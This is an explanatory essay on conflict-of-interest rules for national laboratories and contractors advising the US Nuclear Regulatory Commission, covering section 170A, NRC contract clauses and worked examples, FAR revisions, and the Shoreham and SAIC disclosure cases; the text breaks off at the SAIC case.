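# Conflict-of-interest safeguards when national laboratories advise both nuclear regulators and industry

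## Why the nuclear regulator shares its experts with the industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and nuclear materials. It has engineers but no large research laboratories, so it buys much of its technical advice, often from the national laboratories. These research sites, such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory, belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), and part of DOE's job is to get new reactors built. The laboratories also work with reactor developers, the companies that design reactors and need approval to build or sell them. The scientists who helped a company with its design may therefore be the ones the NRC would most like to ask whether the design is safe.

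Conflict-of-interest safeguards are rules and habits meant to keep advisers' other work from biasing their advice. An agency can make advisers disclose that work, forbid some of it, keep teams apart, or have someone else check the advice. Governments that buy tests of AI models have a similar problem, because some of the testers also work for the companies that build the models.

The nuclear arrangement was no oversight. Congress chose it in 1974, for reasons that were mostly good ones.

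### One agency with two jobs

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) traces the conflict between these roles to 1954, when Congress opened the field to private companies. Two years later, a group of utilities applied to build a reactor in Michigan, later known as Fermi 1. The AEC's own committee of safety experts warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the warning from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the agency then granted a conditional permit. Congressional staff considered splitting the agency soon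 afterward, and the AEC did so again in 1961. Both thought it was too early because the industry was so young.

A later episode involved the laboratories directly. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that experts doubted the containment building would hold if the core melted, which made the emergency cooling system much more important. According to a 2010 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident. The project ran years late, partly because of weak management and partly because the AEC moved money from it and other safety research to develop the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes.

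In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated mock core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The rig differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the tests proved little about working plants. But the results cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents, and the AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from its overseers in Congress.

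Researchers at an AEC site found the problem, and scientists at the national laboratories shared some of outside critics' doubts about the AEC's hurried new cooling rules. The pressure came from the AEC, which owned the laboratories and decided what research to fund and which results to release. Checking only the honesty of individual scientists would not have revealed that pressure.

### Why the laboratories went to the promoters

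The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its licensing and regulatory work to the new NRC. Nearly everything else, including the laboratories, went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which Congress merged into DOE in 1977.

Lawmakers were facing an energy shortage, and besides a more independent regulator, they wanted the Act to create a single agency to work on every source of energy, from coal to sunlight. The AEC's laboratories were the obvious base for that agency. Most of the AEC's work had nothing to do with licensing and would have fit poorly in a regulatory agency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the Senate bill, lists about $1.5 billion for weapons and other military work in fiscal 1975 and about as much for civilian energy.

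The regulator would also have been small. The AEC's regulatory division had about 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees. Its only laboratory, in New Jersey, was worth $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion. In fiscal 1974, the AEC spent $386 million on regulating and developing civilian reactors, of which $54 million went to regulation. The senators called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished" and worried that it would stay that way.

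Under the administration's original bill, the new nuclear regulator would have had to rely on outside contractors or the staff of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) for its safety research. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had 54 people working on reactor safety research, on the development side of the agency. They commissioned experiments rather than running them, and the contractors mostly worked in AEC facilities. The committee rewrote the bill to move most of the 54 to the regulator and guarantee them access to the laboratories, which it considered essential "to complete the separation of nuclear regulation from development."

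That was a real but limited gain. The regulator would have staff who could frame a question, commission the work and judge the answer, but the people who did the work would stay with the agency that developed reactors.

### Research without laboratories

The final Act kept this design. Section 205 gave the NRC a research office and required every other federal agency to help it. Under the text printed in the NRC's *Reorganization Plans and Other Documents Pertaining to the NRC*, agencies must cooperate in setting priorities for the research the NRC requests. They must also supply the research services that the NRC "deems necessary," in their own facilities or through contractors, on a "reimbursable basis," meaning that the NRC pays for them. Finally, they must share information and give NRC staff physical access to their sites.

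The duty also applies to agencies other than DOE. For instance, NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, lists section 205 among its legal authorities. In practice, the duty matters most for DOE, because it has the reactor specialists and test facilities.

House and Senate negotiators described the purpose of the NRC's research as "confirmatory assessment" in their conference report, which the NRC's chairman quoted at length five years later in a letter to Congress (Hendrie 1979). The company that wants a license has to make the case that its reactor is safe, and the research should let the NRC check that case. The agency might repeat a calculation with a different computer model, or pay for a test of a component that the company has tested only once. It needs to know enough to judge the company's claims, but it doesn't need to design a better reactor.

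The negotiators wanted the NRC to have "an independent capability" for developing and analyzing technical information, but they also wrote that "it is not intended that the Commission build its own laboratories." The NRC could be independent of the companies it regulated and could choose its technical questions independently of DOE, but it would still depend on DOE for many of the people who answered them.

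One reasonable argument for sharing experts is that a second set of laboratories would have been very expensive and idle much of the time. A better one is that the people who know how a new fuel behaves in a reactor are usually those who have been developing it, and a laboratory that only checked other people's work might fall behind them. But a confirmation is worth most when the person confirming has no stake in the result. Section 205 guarantees the NRC access to experts without limiting what other work they do or for whom.

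The NRC relied on the national laboratories' experts from the start. By 1979 it was spending more than half its budget on outside goods and services, and about 86 percent of that went to the laboratories, according to GAO's *NRC's Use of Consultants, Contractors, and the National Laboratories* (1979).

Hendrie gave three reasons for using the laboratories. They had outstanding and sometimes unique expertise, they were quicker to hire when time was short, and their advice was "free from conflicts of interest." The NRC was comparing them with commercial firms, and a government laboratory can seem free of conflicts next to a company that also works for utilities, though the claim looks odd now. Even then the NRC had some doubts. One of its proposed criteria for choosing a source was avoiding a real or apparent conflict by going to another government agency instead of a commercial firm, "or vice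 versa." Another allowed for deliberate duplication, where a second, impartial group checks the work of the first.

### Who owns a laboratory, who runs it and who pays

DOE owns the national laboratories, but outside organizations run nearly all of them under contract. The laboratory operator, which may be a company, a university or a nonprofit, employs the scientists. This arrangement is as old as the AEC. When the Senate committee counted who would move to ERDA, it found 5,988 permanent AEC positions and roughly 85,000 contractor employees at AEC laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. A laboratory scientist who advises the NRC is therefore usually employed by the operator and works at a site DOE owns.

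The laboratories get money from three sources. DOE programs pay for research that DOE wants done. The NRC orders work under section 205. Private customers, including reactor developers, pay for tests and analysis, and DOE programs help fund some of this work. This mix of funding is not improper in itself, since test facilities are expensive and it makes sense for several users to share them.

The three payers want different things, however. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants reactors built. It advertises a streamlined process to "help accelerate development of next-generation reactor designs," under which it authorizes some reactors itself. Ponangi and Lutz report that in August 2025 it took on 11 projects from 10 new companies, with a target date of July 4, 2026 for authorizing them. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission document on the program lists DOE as responsible for using the laboratories'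 expertise "to minimize the time required" to get privately funded reactors built and running. DOE is also supposed to help selected companies through the regulatory process.

Some of that help comes from laboratory staff. *Nuclear Facility Licensing and Authorization* (Ferrara, 2024) is a guide to NRC licensing and DOE authorization. A member of Idaho National Laboratory's regulatory development group prepared it through a DOE program in response to questions from industry. This work is useful and harmless, but it shows how close the laboratories are to both the regulator and the industry.

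### What counts as a conflict

An organizational conflict of interest exists when a contractor's other interests or work may bias its advice to the agency or give it an unfair competitive advantage. No one has to show that the advice was bad. Since 1978, section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act has required the NRC to check its contractors for such conflicts.

Biased advice from an organization is easy to confuse with a personal conflict of interest, such as when an engineer reviewing a reactor owns shares in the company that designed it. The agency can deal with a personal conflict by taking the engineer off the job, but an organizational conflict would remain even if all the organization's engineers sold their shares.

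The other risk is unfair competitive advantage. A contractor might see a company's confidential designs while working for the NRC, then use them to win business from that company's rivals. This harms competitors even if the contractor's advice to the NRC was flawless and reactor safety doesn't suffer.

Biased advice is the greater worry for safety, and it can arise in several ways. For example, a small team at a national laboratory might spend two years helping a developer build a computer model that predicts how hot its new fuel gets if the reactor loses its cooling water. The developer then applies for a license, using the model to show that the fuel stays safely below its temperature limit. The NRC wants an independent check, but only a few groups in the country understand this fuel. It calls the laboratory, which suggests the same team because that team knows the fuel best.

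The most obvious danger arises when the developer is still paying the review team for other work, because a harsh review could cost the team that funding. This pressure is also the easiest to remove, by ending the other work or forbidding it during the review.

Even if the developer's contract had ended last year and no more money would ever come, the team would still be reviewing its own work. If its members overlooked a mistake when they built the model, they would probably overlook it again, and if they did spot it, they would have to announce that two years of their work was wrong. Assigning the review to different people addresses both problems.

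But a different team at the same laboratory still works for DOE, which has promised to get reactors like this one running quickly. DOE's mission could influence the laboratory's work without changing any number in the review. The AEC's record suggests, for example, that a follow-up experiment might go unfunded or an awkward result unpublished. To avoid this influence, the NRC would have to find experts outside DOE's laboratories, and for an unusual fuel there may be no suitable ones.

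The hope of later contracts is the hardest of the four to detect. A laboratory group may never have worked for a developer and have nothing to declare. But if the industry grows, developers could become some of its best customers, and a reputation for tough reviews might not help it win their business. A form that asks about current and past clients will not reveal this incentive.

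## How the NRC tests for a conflict and limits a contractor's other work

Four years after it created the NRC, Congress wrote a conflict-of-interest rule for the agency's contractors into law. *Public Law 95-601* (1978), which authorized $333 million for the NRC's 1979 fiscal year, also added the rule to the Atomic Energy Act as section 170A.

The law does not state why Congress wanted the new section, but other parts of it suggest a broader unease about how the NRC bought outside help. Nearly half of the money, $163 million, was for research, most of which the NRC had to buy from others. Congress barred the NRC from signing any contract over $20,000 on domestic safeguards, which protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, unless a majority of the commissioners voted for it. Congress also required a yearly report on the agency's use of contractors, consultants and national laboratories.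 The report had to cover each contract's bidding, work and price, any link to earlier contracts, and how actual spending compared with the price.

Potential conflicts of this kind were common across the government at the time. *Potential Conflicts of Interest in Contracting for Regulatory Analysis* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 156 contracts at several departments and commissions and found potential conflicts in 101 of them. GAO used a broad definition, counting a contract if the firm or its lead researchers had done related studies for the regulated industry, if the lead researchers had recently worked for a regulated company, or if any of them had testified for the industry in an enforcement case or a rulemaking. The total suggests that experts with no ties to industry were hard to find, but it doesn't prove that the analysis was bad or show how common such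 ties were at the NRC in particular.

### The general rule

Section 170A applies when the NRC buys research, development, evaluation, or technical and management support. Before the NRC signs a contract, the prospective contractor must disclose all information the NRC considers relevant to a possible conflict. To sign, the NRC must then find that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided one. If there is a conflict that no condition would avoid, the NRC may still sign, but only if it determines that the contract is in the best interests of the United States and adds conditions to reduce the conflict's effect.

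So the NRC has to look for a conflict before every such contract, whether or not anyone has complained. In its *Final Supporting Statement for 48 CFR Chapter 20*, a 2024 justification of the paperwork it asks of contractors, the agency says its procedure has the same basic principles as the usual one under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rulebook for most of the government. It says the main difference is its own "active role of requesting and evaluating information" before it awards a contract.

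Congress gave the NRC 120 days to publish detailed rules. The current rules, which cover private contractors, are in subpart 2009.5 of the NRC's acquisition regulation and a standard contract clause dated January 1993. The NRC uses separate procedures for its agreements with other government agencies, including those under which DOE laboratories work for it. In 2005 Congress gave the NRC more freedom to use those laboratories despite a conflict, through an amendment now in the US Code's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017). The commercial rules still show what the NRC asks for when it can choose among several bidders.

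### Following a bid

An engineering firm that wants an NRC contract to study cracks in reactor pipes, for example, states on a form in the request for proposals whether it may have a conflict of interest. If so, it has to describe all the relevant facts in writing. Consultants and subcontractors on jobs worth more than $10,000 file the same statement, unless they only provide supplies.

The file then goes to the contracting officer, the official who can sign contracts for the agency. Under the NRC's *Subpart 2009.5*, the "ultimate test" is whether the contract might place the firm in a role where its judgment "may be biased" or give it an unfair advantage over its competitors. This is a low bar because the words "might" and "may" require only a plausible risk of bias.

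The officer asks whether the firm has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment in its work for the NRC, and whether doing the work could give it an unfair advantage over its competitors. The officer is supposed to answer these questions with "common sense and good business judgment," and to look hardest at advice and evaluation that directly inform the NRC's decisions. Work at the site of a licensee or applicant also gets close scrutiny.

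To help the officer, the firm must disclose information in five situations:

- It advises the NRC in a technical area in which it also consults for any organization the NRC regulates.
- It advises the NRC on the same matter, or a similar one, that it is helping a regulated organization with.
- It would evaluate its own products or services, or it has had a substantial part in developing or marketing someone else's.
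- The contract would put it in a conflicting role that might bias its judgment, or would give it an unfair competitive advantage.
- It seeks or does work at a licensee's or applicant's site while working for the NRC in the same technical area at the same site.

The first of these is broad enough that a firm advising any utility on pipe cracks has to disclose that work, even if the NRC's study concerns a different utility's pipes. The fourth is a catch-all, so a firm can't justify withholding information because its situation isn't listed. The disclosure may include the scope and dates of the other job and the name of someone at the client who knows about it.

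A firm that expects a conflict of interest can offer to do only part of the work. The NRC will consider the offer unless the request for proposals rules this out. But it must reject the offer if the omitted work is essential and leaving it out would put the other bidders at a disadvantage.

If the officer finds a real or potential conflict, the officer can disqualify the firm, take measures to avoid or eliminate the conflict, or award the contract under a waiver approved by the NRC's top staff official. A measure avoids a conflict if it removes the cause, for instance by making the firm give up a job for a utility. If the firm kept that job and NRC engineers only checked its work more closely, the conflict would still exist and the officer would need a waiver.

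### What the NRC will and will not accept

The regulation includes nine worked examples, all about an imaginary ABC Corp. Five of them show where the NRC draws the line.

| Example | Work for the NRC | Work for industry | Normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze a reactor component | Similar analyses for the reactor's manufacturer | No contract |
| 2 | Analyze a component unique to one type of advanced reactor | Unrelated projects for several utilities | Contract, with a ban on similar work for the reactor's developer |
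| 6 | One division helps review license applications | Another division provides the same services to a licensee or applicant | No contract |
| 8 | Two-year analysis of a plant redesign, worth $5 million | The firm wants a $100,000 job moving the same utility's spent fuel | The firm may seek the job |
| 9 | Part in a team inspection at a plant, worth $75,000 | Five-year turbine project at the same plant, worth $100 million | No contract |

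Examples 1 and 2 concern the subject of the work. ABC Corp. has industry clients in both, and the NRC doesn't object to that in itself. In example 1, it objects because the firm would be doing much the same analysis for the NRC and industry. It sees no reason to consider a waiver because other good firms are available. In example 2, the NRC is concerned that ABC Corp. might later work for the company developing the reactor, so it requires the firm to agree not to take such work during the contract.

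The NRC's conflict rules apply to a company as a whole, so ABC Corp. in example 6 could not avoid them by arguing that its two divisions are separate businesses with different staff. One division could end up judging the other's work. The NRC's definition of a contractor even includes affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have the same owner. Treating the divisions as one company seems right because, even if their staff never speak, they have the same top managers, who would hear about it if a harsh review upset a good customer.

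A good reputation would not help ABC Corp. either. The regulation makes it irrelevant that a contractor has a "professional reputation of being able to resist temptations" of this kind, because the test is about the position the firm would be in. Reputation would also be a poor test because even an honest firm can overlook its own errors. Many of the best-regarded firms are probably well regarded because they have done so much work for utilities, so a test based on reputation could let through the bidders with the most conflicts.

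A bidder also cannot argue that it has no conflict because the NRC could manage the problem later. The officer has to decide whether a conflict exists before deciding what to do about it. Otherwise, the officer could leave a conflict unrecorded because the plan for handling it looked promising.

In examples 8 and 9, the NRC treats the utility's work as separate from its own, so the firm would not be checking its own work. The remaining concern is the firm's loyalty to a paying customer. In example 8, the NRC's contract is worth 50 times as much as the one the firm wants from the utility, and the NRC considers the risk slight. In example 9, the utility's contract is worth more than 1,300 times as much as the NRC's. ABC Corp. would earn $75,000 for the inspection, and an honest but damning report might annoy a customer who is paying it $100 million.

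Those two cases are far apart, and the regulation gives no ratio at which the answer changes, so a firm that earned $1 million from each side could not predict the result. Contract values are also a rough guide to loyalty, because the spent-fuel job might be the first of many, and the firm may care more about the later ones. One utility can also provide enough work to sustain a small firm for years, and the NRC estimated in 2024 that about 52 percent of the firms that might have to answer its contract paperwork are small businesses.

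### What a contractor gives up

The NRC's standard clause, *2052.209-72 Contractor organizational conflicts of interest*, requires a firm to turn down any other contract that may create a conflict with its NRC work while its NRC contract lasts. The firm must also ensure that its employees working on the NRC contract do the same. If it suspects that a new contract might create a conflict, it must get the contracting officer's written approval before signing.

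The firm also may not help a licensee or applicant with an NRC audit, inspection or review that covers the same kind of activity as its own NRC contract. The one exception is that the firm may explain and defend work it did earlier for a utility if the NRC questions that work. Without this exception, the NRC's own clause could keep the person who did a calculation from answering the agency's questions about it.

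Stricter limits apply when the contractor works at a plant or an applicant's site. Suppose a firm signs a three-year task-order contract with the NRC on February 1, 2027, to assess cooling pumps. This type of contract sets a general subject and lets the agency order particular jobs as they come up. On March 1 the NRC orders an inspection of the pumps at one of Northern Power's two plants, and the firm finishes on September 30.

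From March 1, 2027, until September 30, 2028, the firm may not seek or do pump work for Northern Power at either of the company's plants, even though it inspected only one. (In a similar NRC example, a contractor checks for steam generator leaks at one of a utility's six sites, and three months later the utility asks it to do the same at another. The contractor has to wait until the year is over.) During the same 19 months, the firm may not do any other work for Northern Power at the plant it inspected, and it may not ask for such work until the inspection ends. The contracting officer can make an exception for an unrelated job, such as the spent fuel work in example 8, but not for pump work.

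Now suppose that in June 2027 a different company, Eastern Power, wants advice on the pumps at its own plant and plans to sign a contract with the firm on August 1. Because pumps are the subject of the NRC contract, the firm must notify the NRC before it sends Eastern Power a proposal. The notice must include the price and a description of the work, and it must reach the NRC at least 15 days before the signing, by July 17. The firm can miss that deadline only if it shows in writing that the matter is urgent and that it took proper care to find and report the work.

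The NRC has a right to know about more jobs than it can refuse. It may refuse the Eastern Power job if it has issued, or plans to issue, a task order for pump work at that plant or for pump work in general. It may also refuse if the job would break the limits on site work or on helping companies through a review. Otherwise it has to let the firm go ahead. The firm could then inspect Northern Power's pumps for the NRC while advising Eastern Power on the same kind of pump. That risk may be worth accepting to get specialists to work for the NRC at all, because few would sign a contract that shut them out of their whole field. But a firm that has just recommended a repair method to Eastern Power would find it awkward to criticize that method at Northern Power.

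The one-year wait applies only when the contractor works at a site. A firm that reviews a reactor design from its own offices can't take conflicting work during the contract, but the clause sets no waiting period afterward. This gap matters most for new designs, which may have no site yet. A firm could write its report on a developer's reactor knowing that it could go to work for the developer the week after the NRC contract ends.

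Other parts of the clause deal with unfair advantage. A contractor that sees the NRC's unpublished plans or studies may not use them for private purposes until they are public. It may not compete for NRC work based on what it saw until six months after the contract ends or the information becomes public, whichever comes first. It may not base an unsolicited proposal to the government on such information until a year after publication. It must follow any restrictions that come with other companies' trade secrets. If it writes the specifications for a later contract, it may not take part in the first contract based on them.

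Despite these limits, the contractor may privately use technical data it produces under the contract, as long as it has met the contract's other requirements. In another of the NRC's examples, ABC Corp. proposes a new system for evaluating a reactor component and plans to sell the system to industry later. The NRC could hire the company on condition that it reports its results to the agency before using them privately. The NRC would normally share the data with others so that ABC Corp. had no head start.

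The contractor has to put the same clause into its subcontracts, and subcontractors have to put it into theirs. Otherwise a firm with no conflict of its own could pass the sensitive part of the job to a company that works for the utility. Subcontracts for supplies are exempt, and so are those worth $10,000 or less. Congress set that figure in 1978, and because of inflation it now exempts only smaller jobs than it did then.

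### What the NRC takes on trust

Nearly all of the NRC's conflict review starts with what the contractor tells it. Section 170A lets the agency use any other information it has, but the regulation sets out no procedure for gathering more. Contracts between utilities and consultants are usually private. The contractor vouches only to the best of its "knowledge and belief" that it has no undisclosed conflict, and in a firm with hundreds of projects, the person filling in the form may not know about all of them.

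Contractors once had to certify their answers on the form, which required a review by someone senior in the company. The NRC (1999) downgraded the certification to a plain representation to reduce paperwork, relying on a 1996 law that simplified federal purchasing. Nobody commented on the proposal. The senior review would not have stopped deliberate lying, but it could catch conflicts that the person filling in the form didn't know about, which are probably more common than lies.

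The NRC has little staff time to check bidders' answers. In 2024 it had 633 active contracts and estimated that its staff spent 3,146 hours a year making sure bidders complied with its contracting instructions and requirements. That is about five hours per contract, and those hours cover more than conflicts of interest. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the NRC mostly reads the answers without verifying them. Its main protection is the threat of punishment afterward. The government can end the contract, bar the firm from later ones or sue, as it did in a long case against the contractor SAIC over conflicts the firm had not disclosed.

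Even with complete information, the answer depends on who is judging. Under the NRC's regulation, officers can't decide these cases "automatically or routinely," which seems right, since a fixed dollar limit, for example, would encourage firms to split their contracts to stay under it. But much of the system depends on whether two jobs are in "the same technical area," a phrase the regulation doesn't define. To decide whether a model of fuel temperature is in the same area as a model of coolant flow, a contracting officer would probably have to ask the NRC engineers who want the work done, and they have an interest in the answer being no.

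A more serious weakness, at least for reactor reviews, is that the regulation defines a conflict in terms of a contractor's "present or planned interests" rather than past ones. Section 170A has no such limit. Its phrase "other activities or relationships" could easily cover a job that ended last month. GAO also included past work when it counted conflicts in 1980.

The regulation covers some past work. A firm must disclose that it helped develop or market a product, and under the standard clause it may not evaluate that product for the NRC unless the contracting officer tells it to in writing. These rules would probably apply to a team that had built a developer's fuel model and then had to review it, but they might well not apply to a firm that had spent two years advising the developer on its tests or license application. Once that job was over and no new one was in prospect, the firm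 would have no present or planned interest to declare, even though it would still have a reason to defend its earlier advice.

The rules deal better with individuals' conflicts. GAO found in 1980 that none of the organizations it studied considered these conflicts when they reviewed contracts. The NRC's definition of a contractor now includes the company's chief executives, directors and key staff, so the conflict test covers a lead engineer who consults for a utility on the side. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who left the utility's payroll last year and has no further dealings with it.

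### Changes to the general federal rules

The NRC's regulation takes precedence over the general conflict rules in subpart 9.5 of the FAR, but the agency must still follow the FAR's guidance where the two don't conflict. The FAR is now being completely rewritten.

The rewrite of the FAR's conflict rules started separately. An earlier attempt began in 2011 and ended in 2021 with nothing adopted. In 2022 Congress ordered clearer definitions, examples and standard clauses on organizational conflicts. In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which write the FAR together, published a new proposal in the Federal Register (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). The proposal would move the conflict rules from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. It distinguishes "impaired objectivity" from unfair competitive advantage,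 much as the NRC does with its two questions. It also includes examples in which a regulator hires a consulting firm that lets its employees work for a regulated company at the same time.

The proposal is looser than the NRC's rules in some ways. A contracting officer could accept the risk of biased advice if the expected benefit of using the firm outweighed it and the risk seemed manageable. Existing case law requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated, and the NRC would need a waiver to hire a firm whose conflict it could not avoid. Congress also wanted officers to be able to consider the professional standards and procedures that a bidder follows to prevent conflicts. This is partly at odds with the NRC's refusal to consider reputation, although a binding procedure is better evidence than reputation. The proposal would also exempt small purchases, while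 the NRC puts its clause even into contracts it awards through simplified procedures. The $75,000 inspection in example 9 shows why a regulator might want to include small contracts, since one of them can have the worst conflict.

The proposal then stalled. In April 2025 the government published an executive order calling for a simpler FAR, and the FAR Council, which manages the regulation, began issuing shorter model text for each part. Most agencies adopted the text without waiting for a formal rule. The model text for Part 3 came out on September 11, 2025, according to *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17, and 45*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, and it left out the conflict changes. The council planned to issue a policy on them later, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

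Formal rulemaking on the shorter text began in June 2026, with Part 3 in the first batch. A second batch followed on September 18 and included Part 9, where the general conflict rules have always been. Comments closed on October 19. By then the FAR Council had started eight of its 12 planned rulemakings and had given no date for the final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

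One of the June proposals would give much of the FAR an expiry date. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains that any section not required by statute would lapse after four years unless the council renewed it. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) describes a review of the rules at least every four years.

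The council could not remove the NRC's conflict rules by rewriting the FAR, because they belong to the agency's own regulation and section 170A requires the NRC to have them. The government's acquisition website still carried subpart 2009.5, with its nine examples, in August 2026. However, the NRC can grant exceptions to its regulation to meet the needs of a particular office, so the published text is not a complete guide to how it handles every contract.

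## What happened when contractors did not disclose their industry work

The NRC depends on contractors to report their own industry work. In two cases involving the same company, in 1982 and 1999, the people who most needed to know about that work found out by accident. The first case led to a month of awkward questions at a licensing hearing, and the second led to a ten-year lawsuit.

### A memo at Shoreham

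In 1982 the Long Island Lighting Company was seeking a license to run its new nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. A licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges, was hearing objections from Suffolk County and a group of local opponents. One objection was that neither the utility nor the NRC's staff had systematically looked for systems interactions, in which trouble in one part of a plant disables another.

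The utility's experts said the best way to find such problems was a probabilistic risk assessment, a study that traces the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimates how likely each is. In April 1981 the utility had hired Science Applications, Inc., a consulting firm with about 3,500 employees, to do one for Shoreham.

On June 23, 1982, the NRC's staff gave the judges a plan for questioning witnesses. The plan included a memo written for another purpose, with a meeting summary attached. The summary's first page listed Science Applications as one of the staff's consultants on the risk study for Indian Point, another plant in New York. The board's chairman, Lawrence Brenner, raised the matter the next morning, saying, "This was certainly news to this Board," according to transcripts that Lewis (1982), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, later sent to the judges in a related case.

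In the related case, over the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, Science Applications was the utility's main consultant on the risk study. Brenner and another Shoreham judge also sat on the Limerick board. They had discussed the study at length with the parties, but nobody had mentioned that Science Applications also worked for the NRC. The chairman of the Indian Point board hadn't known either.

A staff lawyer replied that a different branch of the company did the NRC work and that the staff had received assurances that the branches were separate. Brenner asked for a fuller report. He wanted to know whether there was a legal conflict of interest, whether the people preparing a license application had stayed properly separate from the people reviewing it, and why nobody had told him.

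### The same subject at a different plant

In an interim report on July 1, the staff said that Science Applications seemed to have played no part in the NRC's review of Shoreham and that there was therefore no conflict. Brenner thought this missed his concern, which was that the firm was advising both the NRC and utilities on systems interactions. He told the staff that this could be a problem even if the plants were different. He would have been very surprised to learn that the firm had worked for both sides on Shoreham itself, and he didn't mind if it worked for the NRC and utilities on unrelated matters.

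He had a good reason, because witnesses had defended the Shoreham study by comparing it with other risk studies in the industry, and Science Applications had apparently worked on many of those too. Brenner described the argument as "this is the way it is done and therefore it is good." If one firm has shaped most of the studies, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because they may all contain the same mistake.

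The utility answered that only a few firms understood the subject and that the NRC was right to consult one of them. The firm's work on systems interactions had mostly been a survey of methods, and three national laboratories had produced competing reports. The divisions that worked for the NRC and for Shoreham were in different California cities and had different managers. No employee had worked on both the Indian Point review and the Shoreham study. The utility's lawyers also said they had known about the firm's work at Limerick but not at Indian Point.

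These points were fair, but they mostly addressed a charge Brenner hadn't made. Even if separate offices stopped two teams from trading information, the firm could still have a commercial interest in one method.

### Subcontracts that nobody could trace

The NRC staff produced a list of about 50 contracts and task orders to show what Science Applications did for the agency. The jobs that worried Brenner weren't on it. The NRC had ordered that work from national laboratories, through DOE, and the laboratories had hired the firm as a subcontractor. A staff lawyer told the board that it was "very difficult to try and track down the particulars" of such arrangements.

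According to the utility, the company also had no easy way to tell whether the NRC or DOE was paying for a laboratory contract. A disclosure form can't fix this, because a firm can't report a conflict with its NRC work if it doesn't know the NRC is its customer.

The staff had hoped to finish its report by about July 12 but had to ask for more time. By July 23 it had found a good deal of work by Science Applications for three national laboratories. The company had contributed to a review of methods for finding systems interactions for Lawrence Livermore and had advised the laboratory on the Indian Point study. It was also helping Brookhaven write a guide to doing risk studies. Its work for Sandia was a review of the risk studies for Indian Point and for Zion, a plant in Illinois. Two days before the deadline, a staff lawyer told the board that "we were, frankly, surprised by the results."

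The final report partly reversed the interim one. The staff now accepted that "in a very strict sense" the firm's work for utilities might give it a motive to bias its advice to the NRC. The firm had told the Shoreham board that risk assessment was the best way to study systems interactions, so telling the NRC anything else would have been awkward. It also had an interest in avoiding results that would cast doubt on its earlier studies.

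But the staff concluded that none of this mattered at Shoreham. The staff had rejected the firm's advice to rely mainly on risk assessment at Indian Point. It also had not relied on the Shoreham risk study in deciding whether to license the plant. Opponents who doubted the firm's witness could cross-examine him.

That may well have been right for Shoreham, but only because the staff happened to disagree with its consultant. If the staff had taken the advice, it would have had to show that the evidence, rather than the interested firm, had persuaded it. The staff also judged for itself whether the firm had influenced its thinking. Brenner had asked whether the NRC's contract reviewers knew about the firm's utility clients when they approved its work, but the staff described the review procedure at length without answering him.

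The staff also looked into NUS, a consulting firm that had reviewed the Shoreham and Limerick studies for the utilities. NUS had run workshops for NRC employees on an earlier federal study of reactor risks and was advising the agency on safety goals. The staff saw no motive for bias in the workshops because the sessions didn't promote any particular method. The staff had mentioned earlier that even Suffolk County, which opposed the Shoreham plant, seemed to have a consultant who had also worked for the NRC. The field was so small that almost anyone qualified might have worked for several sides.

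Limerick was a harder case. The staff had asked the utility for the risk study and planned to present their own review of it as evidence. Brookhaven was doing that review without help from Science Applications, so the firm wasn't reviewing its own work, but it might still influence the review through the guide it was helping Brookhaven write. The staff's Limerick lawyers thought they had seen references to the firm's NRC work before Brenner raised it, but they hadn't realized what it might mean for the review.

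The staff agreed that parties to a licensing case should disclose such relationships to the judges and to one another when relevant. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board took up the question on September 3 in a separate order, *Memorandum and Order Regarding SAI and Potential Conflicts of Interest* (1982). The board still decided every issue before it in the utility's favor in 1983, according to a later appeal decision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

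### Advice on radioactive scrap

By the 1990s the firm had become Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) and was advising the NRC on what to do with slightly radioactive material. Dismantled nuclear buildings leave behind a lot of metal, some of it only lightly contaminated. Cleanup companies would profit from a permissive standard that let them sell this metal as scrap instead of paying to bury it.

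The NRC had wanted a general standard since the mid-1980s, as the appeals judge Tatel (2010) explained in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*. Congress and the public opposed its first efforts, so it commissioned new studies. In 1992, SAIC won a contract to help with them. It reviewed the scientific literature, estimated the radiation doses people might get from recycled material, and wrote a paper on the NRC's options, which the agency published in 1999. SAIC then won a second contract to continue the work. Under both contracts, it promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose, and it repeatedly certified that it had none.

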